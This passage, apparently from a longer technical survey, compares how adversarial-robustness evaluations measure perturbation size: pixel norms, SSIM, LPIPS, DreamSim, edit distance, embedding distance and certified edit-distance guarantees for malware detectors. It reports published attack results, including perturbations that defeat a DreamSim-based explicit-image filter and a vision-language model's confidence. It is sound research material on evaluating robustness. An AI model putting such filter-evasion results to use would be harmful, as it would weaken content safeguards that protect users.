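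The alternative is to find a pixel budget large enough to contain all the rotations and prove the model safe within it. The proof then also has to cover the vast number of images within that budget that are not rotations of anything. Working with the settings directly gave guarantees two to three orders of magnitude larger.

The drawback is that degrees and hue units have no common scale. If one model withstands rotations of 10° and another withstands a hue shift of 1, the definition doesn't determine which is more robust. Combining both settings in one norm doesn't help, because the result depends on the units. A rotation of 10° with a hue shift of 1 has an L2 size of 10.05, nearly all from the rotation, but measuring the angle in radians changes the size to 1.02 and makes the hue shift account for nearly all of it. Engstrom and colleagues avoided the problem by setting separate limits for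 angle and shift.

Even a single setting can change the meaning of one image but not another. A 180° rotation leaves a plain ball unchanged but turns a 6 into a 9. A car is still a car after a hue shift of 2, but a red traffic light becomes green. The method also cannot assign a size to an image that the chosen transformation cannot produce, such as a photograph with a sticker added, so the evaluator has to list in advance the kinds of change that count.

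### The case for norms

Pixel norms have remained in use because they take almost no computation and are easier to reproduce than the alternatives. Two laboratories that measure the same pair of images get the same number, and they don't have to recruit viewers or agree on a list of transformations.

Pixel norms are also convenient both for constructing attacks and for proving that none can succeed. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total score is above zero. If no value may change by more than ε, an attacker lowers the score most by moving every value by ε in the direction that reduces it, for a total drop of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). If the original score is higher than that, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, so this one calculation covers infinitely many images. Under an L2 budget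 of ε, the worst perturbation is proportional to the weights and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂.

Neural networks are more complicated, but many verification tools enclose each layer between linear bounds and apply similar reasoning. Finding the largest safe budget exactly is impractical for deep networks, so these tools prove that a smaller one is safe.

Attack results are also easier to trust within pixel norms, because gradient methods work well there. These methods repeatedly nudge an input in the direction that increases the model's error, but they do badly on rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that a gradient attack left their CIFAR-10 model with 63% accuracy, while trying all 775 combinations of rotation and shift left it with 3%. Using only the gradient attack would have led them to greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

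The choice of norm is the weakest part of the case. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the original preference for L∞ "reasonable but arbitrary", since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. It treated the choice as a technical point of little practical importance. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers typically choose a p of 1, 2 or infinity without studying how p affects how the perturbations look.

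The choice of norm matters a great deal. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers by their whole robustness-perturbation curves, a model adversarially trained against L0 perturbations came first under L0 and eighteenth under each of L1, L2 and L∞. Certified guarantees depend on the norm too, as Goodfellow pointed out, because each one holds only for the norm used in its proof.

Evaluators can keep these advantages if they claim no more than they measured. Shirian and colleagues still use norm budgets because these make comparisons reproducible, but they note that an L1 budget limits the total change and not how the attacker distributes it. Their capped perturbations were also smaller by LPIPS and DISTS, two distances that rely on trained networks. They report this as lower measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility", because they had not asked anyone to look at the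 images.

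## Learned distances between images

Pixel norms compare two images one value at a time, so they don't account for edges, textures or anything else that spans several pixels. Researchers first tried to capture such patterns with a hand-written formula. Newer distances use patterns learned by neural networks, adjusted to fit people's judgments of similarity.

### SSIM, the forerunner

SSIM (structural similarity), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, compares two images through a small window that slides across both. At each position, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average brightness of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance, which is high when both patches are light and dark in the same places. The score for that position is:

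> SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the formula stable when a patch is nearly black or flat. The score for the whole image is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

If every value in a flat grey patch is 0.5, raising them all by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998 with the original. Raising a random half of the values by 8/255 and lowering the rest by the same amount gives about 0.48, because this adds texture to the patch. All four pixel norms are the same for both changes, since every value moves equally far.

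SSIM still compares matching positions, which is why Sharif and colleagues found such a low score for a slightly rotated image of a horse. If an image of one-pixel black and white stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, its covariance with the original becomes negative and SSIM falls close to −1, the lowest possible score.

### How LPIPS compares two images

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built a distance called LPIPS from networks that already classify photographs. With AlexNet, an early and fairly small classifier, the calculation runs as follows:

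1. Pass both images through the network and record the activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. Each layer has a grid of locations, and each location has a list of activations, one for each kind of pattern the layer responds to. These kinds are called channels.
2. Scale every list to length one, so that the comparison depends on the mix of patterns and not on their overall strength.
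3. Subtract the two lists at each location, multiply each difference by a weight for its channel, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the locations in each layer, and add the averages for the five layers.

In symbols, with aₗₖ and a′ₗₖ for the scaled lists at location k of layer l, Nₗ for the number of locations, wₗ for the channel weights and ⊙ for multiplication item by item:

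> d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₖ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₖ − a′ₗₖ)‖₂²

Suppose a location has two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 for the original image. Scaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If the altered image has activations of 6 and 8, scaling gives the same two values, and the location adds nothing to the distance. If it has activations of 4 and 3, each channel differs by 0.2 after scaling. With both weights equal to 1, the location then contributes 0.08 before averaging.

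Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from BAPPS, a dataset they collected of 484,000 human judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In the main task, a person saw an original patch and two damaged versions and picked the version closer to the original. Each judgment took about three seconds. The damage included noise, blur, shifts and compression, as well as flaws left by real software for tasks such as sharpening video. During training, a small second network used the two LPIPS distances to predict which version people had picked, and the training procedure adjusted the 1,152 channel weights to improve the predictions. About half of the weights ended up at zero.

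A method's score on BAPPS is the share of human choices it matches. When four out of five people pick the same version, a method that also picks it scores 80%. Another person drawn from the same crowd would score 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²), so the human score is lower than the best possible score.

| Method | Standard distortions | Outputs of real software | All BAPPS test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
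| L2 | 59.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 70.6% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 73.9% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| Another person | 80.8% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

SSIM does no better than L2 here, partly because BAPPS includes shifts and warps. Most of the improvement in the table comes from using a classifier's activations at all, and the human judgments add less than one point overall. Retraining all of AlexNet on those judgments raised its score on the standard distortions to 77.7% but lowered its score on the real software to 64.3%. So fitting one set of human choices closely does not guarantee a better distance for other images.

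### DreamSim and whole images

BAPPS patches are too small to show much about pose, layout or the number of objects. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt such as "An image of a [category]". People chose which of two pictures was more like the third. Over ten rounds, the researchers dropped every set on which anyone disagreed and kept only sets with at least six votes. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 sets.

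DreamSim joins the embeddings from three large vision networks into one vector per image and defines the distance between two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Fu and colleagues then adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters to better match people's choices of which of two pictures was more similar to a reference picture. The training penalty is max(0, 0.05 − (d₁ − d₀)), where d₀ is the distance from the reference to the picture people chose and d₁ is the distance from the reference to the other. The penalty falls to zero once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05. The joined networks matched people's choices in 90.8% of the test triplets before this adjustment and 96.2% after it.

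The 96.2% is not comparable with the 69.8% for LPIPS on BAPPS. NIGHTS contains only comparisons on which everyone agreed, so a perfect method would score 100%, while BAPPS also includes comparisons on which people disagreed.

### What a learned distance adds to a pixel budget

Evaluators can keep a pixel budget for the attack and report a learned distance beside it. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, did so for a collection of perturbed images that tests detectors of AI-generated pictures:

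| L∞ budget | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The first doubling of the budget multiplies mean LPIPS by about 2.7, and the second by about 1.7. LPIPS also varies widely between images at the same budget. At 8/255 its standard deviation is 0.07, nearly as large as the mean. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore describe their perturbations as bounded rather than imperceptible at all three budgets.

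LPIPS has no unit, and few readers could say whether 0.09 is a lot. Familiar harmless edits provide a scale. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, perturbed images by up to 8/255 to distort how confident a model appeared, while keeping its answer the same. They also measured two ordinary edits:

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
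|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG re-encoding | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack, up to 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, resized to fit | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS distance from the original is about eleven times that of the JPEG re-encoding and slightly less than that of the crop, which gives anyone who has cropped a photograph a sense of its size. But the crop is much farther from the original than the attack when measured by SSIM, which heavily penalises the slight movement of the picture's contents caused by cropping and resizing. An evaluator who reported only SSIM would make the attack look far gentler than a routine edit.

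The crop is a limited benign reference because people may find the attack's speckle easier to notice, even though the two changes have similar average sizes. The average also doesn't reflect how large some perturbations were. On one image, the attack's LPIPS reached 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that some of the changes are visible on close inspection.

Adding LPIPS to a comparison between attacks can reverse the result. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks prepared on one model and used against others. At a fixed L∞ budget of 16/255, the attacks with higher success rates damaged the images more. When Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks did less damage on almost every measure of image quality, because they needed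 a smaller budget to reach the same success rate. They also cut LPIPS by 17% on average at 16/255, without lowering success rates, by discouraging pixel changes from reaching the limit.

### Setting the budget in LPIPS

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the pixel budget with an LPIPS budget, so the attacker may make any change that keeps the image within an LPIPS distance of ε from the original. Its version of LPIPS gives every channel the same weight and takes the square root of the total, so its budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 0.25 in the formula above. LPIPS distances from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same network, weights and formula.

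An LPIPS budget is harder to enforce than a pixel budget. To keep an image within an L∞ budget, an attack only has to trim any pixel value that has moved too far. No such rule exists for LPIPS, because a network determines where the boundary lies. The stronger of the two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues devised searches for the altered image x′ that maximises:

> (the model's error on x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

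The second term is zero within the limit and grows as the image moves beyond it. The attack tries different values of λ until it finds a harmful image within the limit.

Perceptual adversarial training is adversarial training with a faster version of this attack. The distance can come from a fixed AlexNet or from the classifier being trained, in which case the distance changes during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They used five kinds of perturbation, at sizes that people noticed about equally often. The five were L∞ changes, L2 changes, changes to the coefficients that JPEG files use to store an image, small spatial warps, and shifts in colour. The perceptually trained model in the table measured distance with its own activations.

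| Test | Trained on L∞ | Trained on L2 | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five at once | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Attack with an LPIPS budget | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

"All five at once" is the share of images on which the model withstands all five attacks. The perceptually trained model does far better on this measure than the other two, even though it was not trained on any of these attacks. It would have ranked last in an evaluation that used only L∞.

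Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring the five kinds of perturbation. The perturbations differ enormously in L∞ and L2 size, so a pixel budget wide enough to include a colour shift would also admit very heavy noise. But they are similar in LPIPS size, so one moderate budget covers all five. However, the perceptually trained model classifies only 72.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary model.

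The last row of the table could mean that even the best of these models is fragile, and that the broader budget exposes weaknesses the other attacks miss. It could also mean that the LPIPS budget allows images that a person would consider quite different from the originals, in which case some of the errors should not count.

### Fooling the distance itself

The second reading rests on the main objection to learned distances, which is that LPIPS, DreamSim and similar metrics are neural networks and so share the weakness that these evaluations test for. An attack whose budget is measured with a learned distance searches for images where the distance is wrong, so good agreement with people on ordinary images does not guarantee that the distance still works on the images the attack finds.

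A learned distance harms an evaluation most when it is small for two images in which a person sees different things. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues produced clear examples in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and researchers often use the angle between its embeddings as a distance. Croce and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image to bring its CLIP embedding as close as possible to that of a photograph, and the resulting image looked like noise.

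They found the same failure in a filter for explicit images, which gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With DreamSim as the distance, the filter correctly labelled 95.6% of the explicit pictures. After perturbations of up to 8/255, it correctly labelled 5.4%, and 84% had a safe picture as their nearest neighbour.

Changing the reference image can also reverse which of two images a learned distance rates as closer to it. Perturbing the reference by up to 4/255 reduced DreamSim's agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS from 96.2% to 0.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attacker controlled almost every outcome.

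Laidlaw and colleagues found some evidence that the problem is milder for LPIPS at moderate budgets. Across seven attacks at three sizes each, average LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Two of the seven attacks were optimised against LPIPS itself, where the mismatch should be worst if the objection is right. But the viewers only judged whether two images looked the same, and a change can be noticeable without altering the label.

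### Distances trained to resist attack

Researchers have responded by making the distances more robust. Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained LPIPS on perturbed images to produce R-LPIPS. They later built LipSim, which limits how far an embedding can move when the pixels change. This limit lets them prove that small L2 perturbations will not reverse some of LipSim's choices.

Croce and colleagues started from CLIP. Write φ₀(x) for the original network's embedding of an image and φ for the network in training. For each image, they look for the perturbation δ within 4/255 that maximises ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂², then train φ to reduce that value. The new network, R-CLIP, learns to give a perturbed image nearly the embedding that CLIP gave the clean one. These are the shares of human choices that each distance matched, with the R-CLIP version that they also tuned on NIGHTS:

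| Distance | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, L∞ 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | BAPPS, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 7.0% |
| R-CLIP | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 30.2% |

R-CLIP nearly matches DreamSim on unaltered images and keeps most of its agreement under attack, including L2 attacks that were not used in its training. Robust training usually lowers accuracy, but here it raised CLIP's agreement on unaltered images from 87.2% to 90.6%, even before any tuning on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. When they repeated the grey-image experiment with R-CLIP, they got a recognisable version of the photograph.

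The reply is strong for the kind of attack in the table but incomplete for other cases. On BAPPS, where the differences between patches are subtler, even R-CLIP scores well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the filtering test, R-CLIP without NIGHTS tuning still matched 18.6% of the perturbed explicit pictures to safe ones.

The method is also somewhat circular, because pixel norms still define what it means for the replacement distance to be robust. R-CLIP was trained on perturbations within an L∞ budget and tested with L∞ and L2 budgets. LipSim guarantees that images with nearly identical pixels receive similar embeddings, but a network that gave every image the same embedding would also satisfy that condition. An evaluator who sets a budget needs a guarantee in the other direction, that images with a small learned distance also look similar to a person.

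### Resemblance and the correct answer

Even a distance that perfectly predicted how similar two images look would not show whether the original answer still applies. Suppose someone adds a zero to the dose on one small label in a photograph of a medicine cabinet. LPIPS averages over locations, so it will give little weight to this change, but a model that has to read the dose should now give a different answer.

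A perceptual budget also leaves out conspicuous changes that don't change the correct label, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude stickers deliberately, so a model that passes their test may still misclassify a sign that has one.

Fu and colleagues found a related gap when they tested DreamSim on THINGS, a dataset of people's judgments about which objects belong together as concepts. Training on NIGHTS improved agreement with BAPPS but reduced agreement with THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people choosing quickly between pictures rely more on appearance than on category, but an image classifier's correct answer is usually a category.

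Flipping the reference picture changed fewer of DreamSim's choices than removing colour or shading did. This tolerance suits tests of a model that identifies dogs, since a mirrored dog is still a dog, but not tests of a model that reads road signs, since mirroring a left-turn sign makes it a right-turn sign.

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. Someone sorting by colour would choose the red square, and someone sorting by shape would choose the blue circle. Collecting more human judgments would not settle the question, because the right answer depends on the task.

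## Edit distance in text

A pixel norm compares two lists of equal length, and two sentences seldom have the same length. Researchers therefore count edits, usually with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i units of one text and the first j units of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise:

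> D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

To compute the edit distance between two texts, a computer fills in a table of distances between their opening segments. Each entry is the smallest total from three options: deleting a unit or inserting one, which each add 1, or pairing up the last two units, which adds 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The last entry is the distance between the full texts, and dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1.

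The units may be characters, words or tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. Here are four ways of changing "The drug is safe":

| New sentence | Character edits | Normalised | Word edits | Normalised | Still calls the drug safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is unsafe | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| The drug is not safe | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | No |
| The medicine is safe | 7 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
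| The drug is not dangerous | 11 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.40 | Yes |

Changing "safe" to "not dangerous" takes 11 character edits, because the s and the f are replaced and nine characters are inserted. A budget of four character edits therefore admits both reversals and excludes both paraphrases. Counting words does not separate the two groups either, since the reversal "unsafe" and the paraphrase "medicine" each replace one word in four. Of the two reversals, "unsafe" is the smaller change by normalised character distance but the larger by normalised word distance.

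Some evaluators allow only substitutions and report the share of words changed, which is the normalised word distance without insertions or deletions. Any normalised figure depends on the length of the text. In a 2,000-character leaflet, inserting "not " gives a normalised distance of 0.002.

Tokens complicate the count because a misspelling can split a word into several tokens. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains "medicine" as one token, but "medcine" must be split into "med", "c" and "ine". Dropping one letter is then one character edit, one word edit and three token edits. Tokens can also change when the characters do not. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of splitting the same prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 61.5% when the space before the answer letter was a separate token, and 63.9% when the space and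 the letter formed one token.

### Small edits that change the answer

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. They are four word edits apart, while "Flights to Florida from NYC" describes the same journey as the first sentence and is five edits away from it. These examples come from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. The task is to decide whether the sentences in each pair are paraphrases.

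Some of the pairs came from a program that swapped words or names of the same kind within a sentence and kept the fluent results. Others came from translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether each pair were paraphrases. They rejected 88% of the swaps made from Wikipedia sentences and accepted 95% of the back-translations. The 88% is partly due to selection, because Zhang and colleagues had discarded nearly all swaps that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" becoming "B and A".

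After training on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 90.5% on such pairs but only 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have scored almost as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85.0%, while the score of a simpler model that ignored most word order rose only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

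In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the use of small, answer-changing edits into a general method of testing. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to an original test item, most with a different correct answer. Experts write the inputs and label each one afresh. In one item, a sentence says that two similar dogs face each other in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false.

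The formal definition requires every x′ in the set to satisfy d(x, x′) < ε, as in a fixed-budget evaluation. But Gardner and colleagues let experts judge what was similar to the original but meaningfully different, rather than choosing a formula for d. Some of the edits are not small. Changing one film review from hostile to admiring took several new phrases.

The models did worse on the edited versions of all ten datasets. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not make the reviews much harder to read. If every edit reversed the verdict, an evaluator who reused the old labels would have scored BERT at about 16% and a perfect model at 0%.

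A model that keeps its old answer on a contrast set shows over-invariance. The usual robustness test cannot detect this error because it counts an unchanged answer as correct. Wang and colleagues consider the two kinds of test complementary and recommend using both.

Even among small edits that change the answer, some change the problem much more than others. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had doctoral students with mathematical training edit 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, changing as little text as possible each time. Both edits change the final answer, but the original solution method still works after a simple edit and no longer works after a hard one.

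One original problem asks for all integers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. Treating odd and even numbers separately gives n = 5. The hard version changes 4 to 9 and the second 2 to 3, and asks for the smallest solution. Odd and even no longer settle the matter, and the answer is 10. Huang and colleagues measured edit distance as a share of the original problem's length, and also the cosine similarity of the two versions' embeddings. They describe the hard edits as similar in size to the simple ones. The models' accuracies, however, were very different:

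| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The last column mixes two effects, because the hard versions are both altered and more difficult. To separate them, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to the model applying a familiar method where it no longer worked. For all but three of the 18 models tested, repeating the old answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions.

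### Layout changes that keep the answer

Prompts for language models often contain worked examples, which can be labelled and separated in different ways. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only these formatting choices, including capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a label. Changing "Passage" to "PASSAGE" takes six character edits each time the label appears, but does not change the correct answer.

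Across ten plausible formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Changing the format also sometimes reversed comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

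The choice of a single character can have a large effect on a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators between the worked examples in MMLU prompts. Scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 to 29 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Unclear prompts may explain some of this, because adding a line that named the separator raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on a test of common-sense questions from 52.2% to 77.8%.

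Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to the scoring. Many evaluations compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or search its reply for an exact string, so a correct reply in an unexpected form counts as an error. Hua, Tang and colleagues ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared this scoring with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the known answer. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates on a set of school science questions fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The objection applies directly to the results of Sclar and colleagues, who mostly scored models by ranking the options' probabilities.

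*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this explanation. In 140,000 replies from four models, differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer. An unreadable reply is still a failure for an application that needs replies in a fixed form.

*JudgeSense* (2026) argues that when a language model is used as a judge, evaluators have to measure its sensitivity to its own prompt rather than assume that sensitivity is negligible. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge preferred the same reply under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and another judge did so on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the replies, and these marks closely matched the judge's.

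But the defence is limited, because by those human marks all 12 templates led to the same mark, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions. Average accuracy can stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Robust accuracy would count a question as failed if any template caused an error.

Newer models remain sensitive. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, the table gives the loss in percentage points under the most harmful variant, averaged over the benchmarks:

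| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing a question usually takes many more character edits than adding a few typos, yet all three models lost less accuracy on the paraphrases. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a change will lower a model's accuracy, and to whether the correct answer has changed. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them into plainer language.

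Invalid examples cannot explain losses of this size. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, with help from three experts on the riskiest changes, and 99.8% kept all the information needed for the original answer. Random variation may explain some of the flips in individual answers, since Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once per question. Three damaging word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points, and still by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step. Among the six open models tested, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

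### What an edit-distance certificate guarantees

A certificate for edit distance r guarantees that a classifier gives the same output for every text within r edits of the original. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, produce such certificates for malware detectors, which read a program as a sequence of bytes. Checking every altered file one by one is impossible, so they use random deletion:

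1. Make many copies of the file, deleting each byte with probability p, for example 99.5%.
2. Have a detector, trained on files thinned out in this way, classify every copy.
3. Output the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the copy is one that the original file could also have produced. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the winning class has a share μ of the votes and there are two classes, the output cannot change as long as:

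> μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

The same bound holds when the attacker inserts or deletes bytes. With p = 0.995 and r = 128, the attacker can affect at most 47.4% of the votes, so a winning share of 97.4% is enough. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the method estimates μ from a sample of copies.

On one collection of Windows programs, the detector was correct and certified against any 128 byte edits for 91% of the test files. Its ordinary accuracy at p = 99.5% was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for a detector without random deletion. The median certified distance was 137 bytes, only 0.06% of the file's length. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried made far more edits than the certificates covered, but the method still lowered the success rates of several.

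A certificate guarantees that the model's output stays the same within a given edit distance, even if the correct answer changes. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified for one word edit around "He likes cat" must give all three sentences the same output, so at least one output will be wrong. A certificate for four character edits around "The drug is safe" guarantees the same output for "The drug is not safe". Extending the certified distance would add more sentences of this kind. Some researchers avoid the problem by certifying only replacements from a list of synonyms, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the list.

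These certificates suit malware better, because an attacker has to keep the program harmful. If an edit disables the harmful code, a detector that still flags the file does little harm. A certificate for a harmless program is more of a problem, because changing a few bytes could make the program dangerous and the detector would still classify it as harmless. Huang and colleagues shifted the voting threshold to favour the malicious class, which raised the median certified distance for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

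### Where counting edits works

Edit distance is the right measure when the process that alters the text works one character at a time. For example, a typist hits a neighbouring key or leaves out a letter, or a scanner reads "l" as "1" or "rn" as "m". Engineers rate scanning software by its character error rate, which is the Levenshtein distance between its output and the true text, divided by the true text's length. An evaluator can measure this rate on real documents and set the perturbation budget to match.

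The number of edits can also indicate difficulty when the kind of edit stays the same. As Romanou and colleagues added more typos to questions, the accuracy of two large open models fell fairly steadily. Extra quotation marks, spaces and line breaks had less regular effects, so counting all edits together would have hidden the pattern.

A limit on edits can also describe what an attacker is able to change, which may be only a few characters of a username or product code. Many attacks on malware detectors make a series of small edits, each chosen to keep the program working, so the total distance grows roughly with the attacker's effort.

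Even when the edits are typing errors, the evaluator has to check the resulting text. A reader can tell that "medcine" means "medicine", but cannot tell that "50 mg" should be "5 mg" when the typo is an extra zero.

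## Embedding distance in text

By edit distance, "The drug is safe" is closer to "The drug is not safe" than to "The medicine is safe." Counting character changes does not account for meaning, so researchers turned to embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents one word. A sentence encoder is a neural network that produces one such list for a whole text.

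To compare two of these vectors, u and v, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

> cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖₂‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Suppose the vector for "safe" is (3, 4), for "harmless" (4, 3) and for "yellow" (4, −3). Each has length 5. The similarity of "safe" and "harmless" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and that of "safe" and "yellow" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

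Evaluators state a budget either as a minimum cosine similarity or as a maximum distance, 1 − cos(u, v). Some use straight-line distance instead. Morris and colleagues point out that this choice makes no difference when all the vectors have length 1, because then ‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). For these vectors, a minimum cosine of 0.9 allows the same words as a maximum straight-line distance of about 0.45.

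### Why opposites end up close together

Most word vectors come from programs that read large collections of text and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. This works badly for opposites because they often occur in similar contexts too. For example, people write about expensive and inexpensive hotels in much the same sentences. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) found that words with strongly contrasting meanings occurred in more similar contexts than random pairs did and, on average, in more similar contexts than synonyms did. However, the similarity varied so widely among both opposites and synonyms that context alone could not distinguish them.

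In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected such vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Writing d for 1 − cos, their procedure moves the vectors to reduce the total of three penalties:

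- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which falls to zero once the two vectors are at right angles;
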